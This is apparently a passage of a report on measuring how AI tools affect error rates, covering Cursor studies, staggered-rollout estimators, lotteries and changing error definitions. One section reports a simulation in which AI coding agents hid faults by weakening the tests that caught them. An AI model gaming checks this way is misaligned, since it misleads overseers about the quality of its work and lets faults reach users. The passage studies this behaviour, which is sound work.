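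### Cursor and the quality of code

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in language-model assistant that can change many files at once. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers could not see who was using Cursor, so they searched GitHub for the configuration files that set Cursor's behavior in a project and treated the first appearance of such a file as the date of adoption. They found 806 repositories (project folders) with adoption dates between January 2024 and March 2025.

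For comparison, they selected 1,380 repositories that did not adopt it during the study. They matched these to the adopters by programming language and by the estimated probability of adopting, calculated from each project's age and past activity, including its monthly activity over the previous six months. They followed both groups until August 2025. The main analysis used 801 adopters and 1,172 controls.

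The number of commits, or saved sets of changes, was about 55% higher in the first month and 14% higher in the second, and then the gain disappeared. The researchers' measures of code quality got worse and stayed worse. Warnings from SonarQube, a program that scans code for possible problems, rose by 30%, and code complexity by 41%. Because He and colleagues analysed all outcomes on a logarithmic scale, they assumed parallel trends in proportional terms, which makes sense for projects that range from tiny to enormous.

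The researchers left the month before adoption out of their test of earlier trends because developers might have tried Cursor before adding a configuration file. Every outcome passed that test. They also acknowledged that many projects in both groups probably used other AI tools, so the estimates compare Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, not with programming without AI.

However, the quality results depend heavily on the statistical method. Projects adopted Cursor at different dates, which calls for special estimators. A second widely used estimator gave changes of −10% for warnings and −4% for complexity, neither distinguishable from zero. He et al. suggest that this estimator was imprecise because few projects adopted Cursor in any one month. Imprecision alone doesn't fully explain the difference, because the 95% intervals for warnings implied by their standard errors do not overlap.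 The interval is about −30% to +14% with the second estimator and +18% to +44% with the preferred one.

Another explanation He et al. offer is that the two methods adjust differently for project characteristics that change over time. The preferred method adjusts for the current number of lines of code, which Cursor itself may increase. Abadie et al. advise against controlling for anything the treatment can affect. He et al. say readers should interpret the quality findings with caution, but readers who see only the headline figures of 30% and 41% could easily miss that warning.

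### Projects that chose to adopt

The teams behind these projects chose whether to adopt Cursor. A team might have adopted it to build a large new feature, which would have made the code more complex with any editor. Matching projects on past activity cannot account for such plans.

He and colleagues found larger increases in warnings and complexity in projects where the people who edited Cursor's files also made at least 80% of the commits. They regard this as evidence that Cursor caused the increases. The pattern fits that explanation, but developers choose how heavily to use a tool, and they may use it most when a project is growing quickly, which could itself raise warnings and complexity.

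Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) used nearly the same design in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, a follow-up on more autonomous coding agents, and found that warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%. But this study had a more visible problem, because among projects that had already used an AI code editor, complexity was significantly higher than in the matched controls two months before an agent's first recorded contribution. The researchers call such early differences concerning, though not widespread enough to indicate a sustained difference in trends.

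The adopters also differed from one another. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the follow-up's data by whether each project had saved written instructions for its AI tools. Among projects whose first visible AI tool was an agent, code complexity rose by 53% in those without instructions and by 27% in those with them. The instructions may have helped, or more disciplined teams may both write instructions and keep their code simple. For this reason, the paper describes the finding as a source of hypotheses.

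### Are warnings errors?

SonarQube applies the same rules to every project, which avoids the problem of having different reviewers judge different groups. But a warning only indicates a possible problem. *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults and Changes* (2019) gives its main finding in its title. *Fault Prediction based on Software Metrics and SonarQube Rules* (2021) cites earlier evidence that SonarQube's severity ratings do not correlate with how likely a problem is to lead to a fault.

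He and colleagues examined which kinds of warning became more common in a convenience sample of about 195,000 warnings from the adopting projects. They compared figures from before and after adoption, without a comparison group. New warnings about naming conventions rose from 12 to 33 per project per month, warnings about logic errors from 7.6 to 9.7, and security warnings from 1.8 to 3.8. Most of the increase concerned style and maintainability, although the doubling of security warnings could matter more than all the naming problems together.

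The warning count also depends on how much code a project contains. In a separate model that accounted for code size and the previous month's warnings, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity still rose by 9%. Complex code is harder to understand and maintain, but it can work correctly. Measuring a workflow error rate for software would require a count of finished changes that turned out to be faulty, which the study did not collect.

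## Staggered rollouts and drawing the order by lot

Most organisations deploy a new tool to different teams or sites on different dates, which is called a staggered rollout. Trainers can visit only so many offices a month, and a fault that appears in the first two offices is easier to fix before the tool reaches the other ten. Sometimes the staggering is unplanned, as when the GitHub projects that adopted Cursor each chose their own month.

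Staggering a rollout makes some other explanations for a fall in errors less plausible. If errors fall in three groups of teams in March, June and September, each time just after the group gets the tool, a new application form introduced in March cannot explain all three falls. Teams still waiting for the tool may also make a better comparison than teams that will never get it. He et al. compared early adopters of Cursor with both later adopters and projects that never adopted it.

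*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a well-known early example, studied the staggered introduction of a language-model assistant among more than 5,000 customer support agents. It found that agents with access resolved about 15% more issues per hour. This mainly measures speed, so it does not show whether error rates changed.

### How an improvement can look like +1

For years, economists usually analysed staggered rollouts with a two-way fixed effects regression, which extends difference-in-differences to many groups and dates:

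Y(i,t) = a(i) + m(t) + β·D(i,t) + error

Here Y(i,t) is the error rate of team i in month t, a(i) is a constant level for that team, and m(t) is a shift that all teams share in that month. D(i,t) is 1 if the team has the tool that month and 0 otherwise. The regression estimates the tool's effect as a single number, β.

An invented example with two small groups, separate from the benefits office, shows what can go wrong. The early group gets a tool in period 2 and the late group gets it in period 3. Without the tool, both groups' error rates would have stayed at 10%.

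| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 10% | 9% (with tool) | 7% (with tool) |
| Late group | 10% | 10% | 9% (with tool) |

The tool lowered the early group's error rate by 1 point at first and by 3 points in the next period, as people learned to use it. It lowered the late group's rate by 1 point. These three effects average −1.67 points.

Between periods 2 and 3, only the late group's access changes. The regression therefore uses the early group as a control, although that group already has the tool:

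(9 − 10) − (7 − 9) = +1 point

The early group's rate fell by 2 points in that step, and the regression treats this fall as what would have happened to the late group without the tool. The late group's rate fell by only 1 point, so the tool appears to have raised it by 1 point.

Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, showed that β is a weighted average of all the two-group, two-period comparisons in the data. This example has two such comparisons, and the regression weights them equally. The comparison from period 1 to 2 correctly gives −1, because the late group does not yet have the tool. The comparison from period 2 to 3 gives +1. β is therefore 0, even though the tool reduced errors in both groups.

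Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, call comparisons with groups that already have the treatment "forbidden comparisons". They also work out how much each effect counts towards β in a rollout with these dates:

β = (early group's effect in period 2) + ½ × (late group's effect in period 3) − ½ × (early group's effect in period 3)

With the numbers above, this is −1 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 0. Because the last weight is negative, a larger eventual improvement in the early group makes the tool look worse. If that group's error rate had fallen to 5% in period 3, β would have been +1.

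According to Goodman-Bacon, β can be read causally only if trends are parallel and effects stay constant over time. If the tool had lowered errors by a constant 1 point from the start, β would correctly have been −1. Effects that fade produce the opposite mistake. If the tool cuts errors by 3 points in each group's first period of use, but by only 1 point in the early group's second, β is −4, a larger reduction than either group had in any period.

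Fading effects distorted a well-known estimate of how much American households spent out of their tax rebates. The spending came mostly in the first month, but the original regression gave heavy weight to the first week and negative weight to some later weeks. When Borusyak and colleagues reanalysed the spending, their estimates were about half as large.

Language-model tools are unlikely to have constant effects, since users learn, habits change and developers update the model.

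### Two repairs

Both main fixes estimate what would have happened without the tool by using only teams that don't have it. To show how they work, we can add a third invented group that never gets the tool and whose error rate stays at 10%.

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, estimate a separate effect for each group and period, which they call a group-time average treatment effect. The analyst proceeds in three steps:

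1. Sort the teams into groups by the date they first had the tool.
2. For each group and each period since its launch, calculate the change from the last period before its launch. Subtract the change over the same periods in teams that still lack the tool.
3. Average the results, using weights chosen for the question at hand.

The second step gives these effects:

- early group, period 2: (9 − 10) − (10 − 10) = −1
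- early group, period 3: (7 − 10) − (10 − 10) = −3
- late group, period 3: (9 − 10) − (10 − 10) = −1

A simple average gives −1.67, the true figure. To see whether the benefit grows, an analyst can average by time since launch, which gives −1 in the first period and −3 in the second. Only the early group has used the tool long enough to contribute to the second figure, so the growth could also reflect something about that group.

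Adding the third group to the original regression helps less. It moves β from 0 to −1, which has the right sign but is too small in magnitude, because the regression now gives the 3-point effect zero weight.

The imputation estimator of Borusyak and colleagues uses the same regression equation but estimates the team levels a(i) and the monthly shifts m(t) only from observations without the tool. Adding a team's level to a month's shift predicts the team's error rate that month had it not had the tool. The analyst subtracts each prediction from the observed rate and averages the differences. All the predictions in the example are 10%, so the answer is again −1.67.

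The two methods can give different results on real data because they use the earlier months differently. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method measures each change from the last month before launch. Imputation uses every earlier month, which in the invented benefits office would base the six assisted teams' starting level on 36,000 checked cases rather than 3,000. In the tax-rebate data, one version of Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator gave confidence intervals about 50% longer than imputation's, and another gave intervals 2 to 3.5 times longer. Imputation gains this precision by assuming that trends were parallel throughout the earlier period. If the groups drifted apart in month 3, that drift would distort imputation's estimate.

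Neither repair helps if the teams that went first would have improved faster anyway.

### How often the choice of estimator matters

Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to find and rerun 1,430 staggered analyses from 116 economics papers. Switching from two-way fixed effects to a method like Callaway and Sant'Anna's reversed the sign of the estimate in about 15% of comparisons, and switching to imputation reversed it in 12%. Much of this was noise, since the two estimates had opposite signs and differed significantly in only about 4% and 3% of comparisons, respectively. Negative weights typically made up only a small part of the total.

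The newer methods are less precise, with standard errors that were on average 40% larger for the first method and 9% larger for imputation. Hull takes no position on whether the reversals are rare enough to ignore, but suggests running a newer estimator as a check.

The problem looks worse in business research. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) applied the same procedure to two business journals and found sign changes in 25% and 18% of comparisons. These figures come from fewer than 30 papers for each method, so one paper can change them considerably. Still, the studies resemble workplace deployments more closely than most economics papers do, since many cover a decision by a firm or platform over a short period. The methods disagreed most where units entered and left the data and where no unit remained untreated.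 Both conditions are common when an organisation reorganises its teams and eventually gives everyone the tool.

### A test on simulated teams

Researchers can't tell which estimator came closest to the true effect in real data, because they don't know the true effect. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) avoided this problem by simulating 5,000 software teams for a year. Some adopted AI tools in week 16, 24 or 32, and about 30% never did. Alenezi ran each adopting team again without the tools, using the same random numbers, so the difference between the two runs was the true effect.

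The outcome was the change failure rate, the share of software releases that fail in use. In the simulation, AI raised it by 4.14 percentage points.

| Method | Estimated rise (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 4.14 | |
| Before-and-after comparison | 4.53 | 4.40 to 4.67 |
| Two-way fixed effects | 3.82 | 3.65 to 3.95 |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 4.33 | 4.07 to 4.63 |

The before-and-after estimate was too high because defects were becoming more common in all the teams, with or without AI. The two-way fixed effects estimate was too low because the harm grew after adoption. Only the interval from Callaway and Sant'Anna's method contains the true effect, partly because it is the widest.

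With fewer teams, sampling error would be much larger than these differences between methods. Alenezi drew smaller panels from the same population and found that 48 teams gave an 89% chance of detecting the rise in failures. Scaling up the interval in the table suggests that an estimate from 48 teams would have a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way. Detecting which teams the tools hurt more took far more teams. The true rise was 5.6 points in teams with weak testing, review and release practices and 2.8 points in teams with stronger practices. The chance of detecting that difference was 61% with 192 teams and 91% with 384.

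Real organisations would probably need more teams than the simulation did, because it recorded every failure and adoption date without error. It also set adoption dates independently of the teams' other characteristics, so it could not test what happens when stronger teams adopt first.

The simulation tests methods and is not evidence about real software teams. The 4.14-point rise follows from the numbers Alenezi chose to describe how AI affects the work, such as how many extra defects it introduces. None of those numbers had been measured directly.

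### Change.org's staggered launch

Change.org, a website for online petitions, launched a language-model writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before it launched the tool in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used Australia as the comparison and ended its main analysis before Australia got the tool, so no country with access served as a control.

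Access made the median petition 54 words (49%) longer and raised its reading level by about a grade and a half. Petitions also became more alike, and independent raters scored the writing quality of those written with access almost one standard deviation higher.

However, the petitions did not do better. The main measure was whether a petition received at least one comment within 30 days. The share of petitions that received one fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3, so the data fit either a modest fall or a very small gain. The week-by-week estimates look worse, mostly around 5 points down, but that could be because the reference week was unusually good.

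Second petitions tended to do worse than first ones whether or not the writer had just gained access. Among writers who posted petitions both before and after they got access, the odds of receiving a comment were 25% lower for the second petition than for the first. Among writers who had access both times, the odds were 34% lower, so the 25% drop alone is not evidence that access did harm.

The study's main weakness is that it used only one country as the comparison. Anything specific to Australia in those eleven weeks, such as a national political campaign, could look like an effect of the tool. Corpus and colleagues got similar results when they built a comparison that also included New Zealand and India. Comments measure public support rather than error, but a benefits office should likewise expect that a better-written decision may not be a correct one.

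Change.org itself ran A/B tests of the tool from April to September 2023. In an A/B test, a website shows different versions to different users, usually at random. This might have been a stronger experiment, but the researchers did not know which users had seen the tool, so they excluded those months.

### Drawing the order by lot

In a stepped-wedge trial, the organisation draws lots to decide the order in which sites get the model, so a manager's reasons for putting certain teams first can't bias the comparison.

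Suppose the invented benefits office had planned to give the assistant to all 12 teams, three at a time, after months 12, 15, 18 and 21. It could have drawn the order by lot, but with so few teams there would have been a real risk of the three best teams still coming first. To reduce that risk, the office could have sorted the teams by their past error rates into three sets of four, then drawn one team from each set for every wave.

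A lottery also lets the analyst test whether the result could be due to chance without relying on standard errors, which tend to be too small when there are few teams. There are 369,600 ways to divide 12 teams into four ordered waves of three. If the assistant had no effect on any team, the error rates would have been the same under every order. The analyst can therefore recalculate the estimate under each possible order, or a large random sample of them, and count how often it is at least as extreme as the estimate from the order actually drawn. If the office had drawn within sets of four, the analyst would use only the orders possible under that procedure.

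Even when the order is drawn by lot, the analyst has to compare teams within the same month. More teams have the tool late in the rollout than early, so observations with the tool tend to come from later months. In this plan, the average month is 20 with the tool and 16 without it. If errors were falling by 0.1 points a month everywhere, a comparison that pooled all months would make a tool with no effect seem to lower errors by 0.4 points.

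Drawing the order by lot also does not fix two-way fixed effects when the effect grows with experience. Hull notes that as-good-as-random assignment rules out a reversed sign, which holds if a tool's effect in a given month does not depend on how long the team has had it. If the two groups in the earlier example were identical and a coin toss decided which went first, the regression would give 0 either way. A stepped-wedge trial of a tool that people must learn to use therefore still needs one of the repaired estimators.

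### Assigning by worker or by site

The office could draw lots for individual caseworkers instead of whole teams. Penda Health's clinics divided access this way. Individual assignment creates many more units, and a bad month for a team affects colleagues both with and without the tool.

The drawback is contamination, or spillover between people who work side by side. If caseworkers without access get a quarter of the benefit through their colleagues, a true effect of −0.8 points will appear as −0.6.

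Detecting the smaller contrast with the same reliability would also take about 1.8 times as many cases. Assigning whole teams reduces precision too, because of clustering. The correlation of 0.002 from the earlier example increases the number of cases needed about as much as that contamination does, while a correlation of 0.01 multiplies the variance by six.

Assigning the tool by worker often gives a more precise estimate than assigning it by team. But it risks bias from contamination, when staff share the tool with colleagues who weren't assigned it, and more data will not remove that bias. Adding teams, if the office can, will reduce the noise from assigning by team. Assigning by site is safer when there are dozens of sites in different buildings. With only 12 teams, the choice is closer and depends on how easily staff could share the tool.

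### Access and use

Drawing lots determines who may use the assistant, but staff still choose whether to use it. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone who had access with everyone who did not, whether or not they used the assistant.

Comparing assisted cases with unassisted ones would lose the benefit of drawing the order by lot, because caseworkers choose when to use the assistant. Suppose half the cases are simple, with an error rate of 4%, and half are hard, with a rate of 12%. If caseworkers with access use the assistant on all their simple cases and none of their hard ones, their assisted cases will have an error rate 8 points lower than their unassisted cases, even if the assistant has no effect. Comparing all the cases of staff with access to those of staff without it gives 8% in both groups, which correctly shows no effect.

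Corpus and colleagues also measured access, because they could not reliably tell which petitions people had written with AI. A detector they built for Change.org's tool suggested that the tool had produced more than half of the petitions written by people with access to it.

Managers usually need the intention-to-treat effect, since an organisation can grant access more easily than it can control use. This effect can understate how much the tool changes error rates when people use it. If access lowers the error rate by 0.8 points and staff use the assistant on half their cases, the average effect on those cases is −0.8 ÷ 0.5 = −1.6 points. This calculation assumes that access doesn't affect the other half, which could be wrong if the assistant saves time that caseworkers then spend on harder files they handle without it.

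### When everyone has the tool

Once the last team receives the assistant, no team is left to show what would have happened without it. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains that imputation cannot estimate the monthly shift m(t) for a period in which every unit has the treatment. Without the third group, the small example has this problem in period 3. Both repairs can then estimate only the early group's first effect, −1, and miss the 3-point improvement.

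In the office's four-wave plan, the last comparison ends with month 21. By then the first wave has had the assistant for nine months, so the trial cannot measure the assistant's effect after a year of use unless the analyst assumes something about how the effect changes over time. Collecting data after month 21 would not remove the need for that assumption.

Full rollout also makes it harder to check for trends before launch. Borusyak and colleagues show that if every team eventually gets the tool, an event-study regression with a separate term for every month before and after launch has no unique solution. A steady change over calendar time fits the data as well as a steady change that depends on how near each team is to its own launch. Statistical software may pick one of these arbitrarily and report what looks like a trend. Keeping a few teams without the tool removes the ambiguity. Otherwise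 the analyst has to assume the tool had no effect before it arrived.

### What the wait costs

The main objection to holding teams back is that it delays the benefits of a good tool. If the invented office withheld the assistant from six teams for a year, they would decide 360,000 cases without it. If the assistant prevents 0.8 errors per 100 cases from the start, the delay would allow about 2,880 avoidable wrong decisions, but if it adds errors at that rate, the delay would spare claimants the same number. Before the trial, the office does not know whether the assistant would prevent errors or add them.

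If the office can train only three teams a quarter, nine teams must wait until at least the second quarter whatever the order, so drawing lots adds no delay. It does prevent the manager from starting where the need is greatest or where staff are best prepared for problems. The office can first run a short pilot with volunteers to find the worst faults, then draw lots among the remaining teams.

The case for staggering the rollout is weaker when the organisation could deploy everywhere tomorrow. A year is a long time to wait for results on software that its developer may replace within months, and a trial with 12 teams may end with an interval too wide to show whether the assistant changes the error rate. Delaying only a few randomly chosen teams, for a shorter time, would allow fewer preventable errors. Holding back two teams for six months affects 60,000 cases, or about 480 preventable errors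 if the assistant works as hoped, but two teams provide a much noisier comparison than six. Such a comparison may detect serious harm, but it is unlikely to detect an improvement of 0.8 points.

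## When the definition of an error changes

Drawing lots and comparing teams within the same month guard against other causes of a change in the work. They give much less protection if the office starts counting something different. Offices often do this when they install a new system, because they rewrite their forms, codes and dashboards at the same time. Four parts of the count can change:

- The definition is the list of faults that make an item wrong. An office may drop a fault because the new software is supposed to prevent it, or because the new review form has no box for it.
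- The severity threshold is the size a fault must reach before it counts, such as SNAP's $56 tolerance. Managers may raise it at launch so that reviewers concentrate on costly mistakes.
- Eligibility determines which items reviewers can check. If the software marks some cases as safe, checking them may seem a waste of time.
- The denominator is the number by which the office divides its errors. New software may store the same work in different units, so that one case becomes two decisions.

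Automating the count can also change the definition. *The Best of Both Worlds* describes a system that combines a language model with fixed rules to find urinary infections in hospital patients with catheters. The developers used the official US definition but left out the blood cultures needed to identify one type of infection, which reaches the blood without causing urinary symptoms. A hospital that relied on this system alone would record no infections of that type.

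### One clerical fault in the invented office

Suppose reviewers in the invented benefits office used to count a wrong reference number on a decision letter as an error. When the assistant goes live, the office stops counting it for all 12 teams, so it is included in the month-12 error rates but not the month-24 rates. This affects only cases with no other error, because a case with a second error still counts as wrong.

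A fair comparison applies the new rule to both months. The table shows this comparison under two assumptions. In the first, the fault made up 0.8 points of the month-12 rate in both groups. In the second, it made up 1.2 points in the teams with the assistant and 0.4 in the others.

| | Month 12, old rule | Month 12, new rule | Month 24, new rule | Change under new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With assistant, fault 0.8 | 8.0% | 7.2% | 6.0% | −1.2 points |
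| Without assistant, fault 0.8 | 8.4% | 7.6% | 7.2% | −0.4 points |
| With assistant, fault 1.2 | 8.0% | 6.8% | 6.0% | −0.8 points |
| Without assistant, fault 0.4 | 8.4% | 8.0% | 7.2% | −0.8 points |

If the fault made up 0.8 points in both groups, difference-in-differences still gives −1.2 − (−0.4) = −0.8 points, because the change in definition cancels out. The trend projection has no second group, so the change remains in its estimate. If the fault made up 0.8 points in every earlier month, applying the new rule to those months lowers the projected rate for month 24 from 6.8% to 6.0%, and the estimated effect disappears.

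If the fault made up 1.2 points in one group and 0.4 in the other, both groups improved equally and the assistant had no effect. The original calculation would still show −0.8 points, all of it from the new definition:

false effect = (−1.2) − (−0.4) = −0.8 percentage points

The groups could easily differ in this way, for example if managers gave the assistant to the teams whose letters had the most clerical mistakes. If only the assisted teams switched to the new review form, the effect of the switch would not cancel out when the groups were compared, and a fault that accounts for 0.8 points of the error rate in both groups would produce a false effect of −0.8 points.

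Dropping a fault from the definition of an error can also hide a benefit. If an office no longer counts wrong reference numbers as errors, and the assistant always fills in the right one, the measured error rate will not reflect the errors that the assistant prevents.

### Catheter infections in US hospitals

In January 2015, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its definition of a catheter-associated urinary tract infection. The case is useful even though it involved no language model, because CDC estimated how much of the subsequent fall in reported infections came from the new definition.

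Hospitals stopped counting a case as an infection if the laboratory had found only yeast or other non-bacterial organisms. Yeast in urine is usually harmless colonization rather than infection. CDC also raised the minimum microbe count for a culture to 100,000 colony-forming units per millilitre.

CDC tracks these infections by dividing the number hospitals report by the number predicted from an earlier baseline. CDC's *2015 SIRs Using Historical Baselines* shows that this ratio fell 43%, from 1.00 in 2014 to 0.57 in 2015. CDC attributes much of the drop to the new definition. CDC's *FAQs* explain that hospitals counted infections under the new rules, while the predicted number was still based on the old ones.

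When CDC removed the non-bacterial infections from the 2014 figures, the drop shrank to 17%. Even 17% probably overstates the real improvement, because it includes the effect of the higher threshold.

In the same year, a federal quality program began to require reports from many ordinary wards as well as intensive care units, and the number of catheter-days in the data rose from 19.2 million to 25.9 million. CDC's predictions account for the type of ward, but a simple comparison of infection counts would mix the effect of the added wards with the effect of the new definition.

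Some of the excluded infections were then counted in another category. Hospitals had sometimes attributed yeast in a patient's blood to a urinary infection, which kept the case out of the count of bloodstream infections linked to central lines (tubes into large veins). Once yeast no longer counted as a urinary infection, these cases could enter the bloodstream count. The ratio for those bloodstream infections rose by 21.8%, which CDC attributes largely to this and other changes in the reporting rules. An office that drops a category of error should likewise check whether counts in related categories rise.

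The new definition also made a government target, a ratio of 0.75, easier to reach. CDC warned that hospitals might appear to have met the target while still needing to prevent more infections, and advised them to aim for 0.55 or lower until it had updated the predictions.

An outcome that doesn't depend on the definition can help expose this kind of change. *Catheter-associated urinary tract infections (CAUTIs) and non-CAUTI hospital-onset urinary tract infections* cites earlier research suggesting that recorded infections declined mainly because of the new definitions, while the rate of positive urine cultures did not seem to change.

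### When fewer cases reach the check

A hospital usually needs a urine culture to record one of these infections, so a system that limits cultures changes which patients can be counted. *Dropping the urine culture* (Torres, Lyden and colleagues, 2025) studied a Nebraska hospital that replaced its ordinary culture order with an electronic panel in April 2015. The panel used fixed rules, not a language model. For most patients, it allowed a culture only if staff had documented symptoms and a urine test showed enough white blood cells.

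Cultures per patient-day fell by 55%, and recorded infections per catheter-day fell by 40%. The researchers had rescored the 2014 infections under the 2015 rules, so the new national definition does not explain the fall in infections. Many patients with catheters have bacteria in their urine without being ill, so some of the infections no longer being recorded were probably false alarms. Others may have been real infections that nobody tested for. Torres and colleagues did not track bloodstream infections at their hospital, although they cite earlier studies that found no increase after similar restrictions. The hospital was also running a wider prevention campaign, which may account for part of the improvement.

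The size of the drop also depended heavily on the denominator. Infections fell by 63% per patient-day but only 40% per catheter-day, because catheter use fell by 39%. The patient-day rate includes the benefit of avoiding catheters, while the catheter-day rate measures only the risk while a catheter is in place. The catheter-day rate can rise when staff remove catheters from low-risk patients and leave them in high-risk ones.

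### Meta's fall in enforcement mistakes

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced changes meant to allow more speech and reduce wrongful removals of posts. It halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). By the next report, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 75%.

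Meta attributed the first fall to switching off automated systems that made too many mistakes, giving others more information, requiring more confidence before removing a post, and relying more on users to report less severe violations. It did not list language models among these steps, but it had begun using them in some circumstances to take posts out of reviewers' queues when it was highly confident that the posts were harmless.

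Using a model to filter a review queue changes which posts are counted. Suppose reviewers have a queue of 1,000 posts, 100 of which break the rules. If the model removes 500 harmless posts from the queue, the share that break the rules doubles from 10% to 20%, even though users' posts haven't changed.

The fall in mistakes is hard to interpret because it is a fall in the number of mistakes rather than the error rate. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that wrongful removals rise with total removals, even if the share that are correct stays the same. If 15% of removals are wrong, halving removals from 1,000,000 to 500,000 cuts mistakes from 150,000 to 75,000 without any improvement in accuracy. Meta removed less content in a range of policy areas in early 2025, but its announcement gave no US totals for removals or mistakes.

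Meta defines precision as the share of its removals that are correct. It estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, not counting action against large spam attacks. Its first published precision figures, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), showed that less than 10% of removals on Facebook and less than 13% on Instagram were wrong. By mid-2026, the shares were about 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

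Accuracy therefore probably improved, but we can't tell from these figures by how much. The December estimate is a wide range, and the later figures are worldwide while the 50% and 75% reductions apply to the United States. The standard for an error can also change. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers judge sampled removals against Meta's own policies, so rewriting a policy can turn a correct removal into a mistake or the reverse.

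These measures also leave out harmful posts that Meta fails to remove. Requiring more confidence before a removal should reduce wrongful removals but may leave more harmful posts online. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% in early 2025, and Meta attributed this partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Similarly, an office that counts only wrongly refused benefits would miss any increase in wrongly granted ones if it began approving more claims.

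### Failures per deployment

Software teams face the denominator problem whenever they change how often they release code. DORA, a research program on software delivery, counts a deployment towards the change failure rate if it requires immediate intervention. If a team releases ten code changes in one deployment and one change is faulty, the deployment fails and the failure rate is 100%. If the team releases the same changes in ten deployments, the rate is 10%, although the same fault reaches users. Smaller releases may still be worthwhile because faults are easier to find among fewer changes.

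Alenezi examined this effect in another part of the simulation that tested the staggered-rollout estimators. The AI agents in this experiment generate tests, repair failed builds, speed up releases and help diagnose failures, but they write no product code. Alenezi compared a team with weak engineering practices to one with strong practices.

| | Change failure rate | Deployments per week | Failed deployments per week |
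|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker team, no AI | 23.5% | 3.6 | 0.85 |
| Weaker team, AI agents | 16.7% | 4.8 | 0.81 |
| Stronger team, no AI | 1.8% | 17.8 | 0.31 |
| Stronger team, AI agents | 1.7% | 23.3 | 0.41 |

The weaker team's failure rate fell by 29%, but its weekly failures fell by only 5%. Most of the drop in the rate came from splitting the work into more releases, averaging 6.7 changes each instead of 10.7. In the stronger team, the failure rate hardly changed, while weekly failures rose by about a third.

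The stronger team had more failures because the simulated agents sometimes hid a fault, for example by weakening the test that had detected it. Strong tests detect more faults, which gives the agents more chances to hide them. Alenezi assumed that agents hid the fault in 15% of their repairs, then varied that and other assumptions. Agents lowered the stronger team's failure rate in every run where they hid fewer than 5% of the faults, but in only 2.5% of runs where they hid 20% or more.

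Alenezi recommends reporting two measures alongside the usual ones. Failure intensity is the number of failed deployments per week, which a team cannot lower by adding successful ones. Planned deployment frequency leaves out emergency fixes. When the weaker team used AI to write code, without the agents, its deployments rose from 3.6 to 5.2 a week, but planned deployments stayed at 2.5, so all the extra deployments were emergency fixes. The deployment rework rate, DORA's term for the share of deployments that are unplanned responses to incidents, rose from 31% to 52%.

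None of these measures is sufficient alone. The rework rate is another ratio per deployment, so extra planned releases can lower it. Failure intensity counts failures per week, so it may rise when a team ships twice as much code, even if each change is just as safe. Measuring faults per code change would account for that. In the stronger team, faults that escaped testing and review rose from 0.026 to 0.036 per change, so the agents had made the software worse.

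*A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) describes how even these standard measures have changed in name, definition and scope since 2014. DORA added the rework rate in 2024. If a company installs an AI coding tool and an updated dashboard at the same time, its before-and-after comparison may use two different measures.

If a team in a benefits office makes 400 errors in 5,000 cases, its error rate is 8% of cases. If a new system divides each case into two decisions and the team still makes 400 errors, its error rate becomes 4% of decisions.

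### Keeping the counts comparable

The simplest protection is to fix the definition of an error before launch. The invented office would write down which faults count, with examples, as well as the threshold, the eligible cases, the denominator and how long after a decision an error can still count. Alenezi's proposed protocol for real software teams includes failures within seven days of a deployment and repeats the analysis with three and 14 days, whereas the simulation includes only immediate failures. Switching from immediate failures to the seven-day window could raise the recorded failure rate even if the software stayed the same.

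Keeping a bad definition has drawbacks, and CDC had good reasons to stop counting yeast. But an office can use a better definition for daily management while reviewers keep applying the old one to a sample for the evaluation.

Scoring the same cases under both rules shows how much the definition matters. Suppose reviewers rescore the 3,000 cases from each group in month 12 and find that the dropped fault was the only error in 36 cases from the assisted teams and 12 from the others, which are the 1.2 and 0.4 points in the example. The false effect is −0.8 points, with a 95% interval of about −1.25 to −0.35 if the cases are independent. With only 300 cases from each group, reviewers would expect to find about four such cases from the assisted teams and one from the others, too few to be useful.

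The office should also double-score cases from after the launch, because the assistant may have changed how common the fault is. The same reviewers should apply both rules, so that the office does not mistake a difference in strictness between reviewers for the effect of the new definition.

If the old records are detailed enough, the office can recompute the whole earlier series. CDC's *Analyzing HAI Data over a Time Period with Different Definitions* (2016) gives hospitals a procedure:

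1. Export the individual infections from the earlier period.
2. Keep only those that meet the new criteria, in this case at least one bacterial organism and a count of at least 100,000.
3. Divide the new total by the original number of catheter-days and compare it with the later rate.

CDC calls the result an estimate, because hospitals never recorded some of the information needed to apply the new definition in full.

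Recomputing can also account for changes in eligibility. *Association Between Federal Value-Based Incentive Programs and Health Care–Associated Infection Rates* used the new laboratory criteria to decide which urinary infections to count in every year. It also included only adult intensive care units that had been required to report since 2012, so the wards that joined in 2015 could not affect the trend.

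If the office publishes counts beside rates, readers can see changes it has not adjusted for. For each group and month, it could report how many cases were decided, eligible, checked and marked as wrong, and how many had each type of fault. Readers could then easily see when a rate fell because the denominator doubled.

### When the old cases are gone

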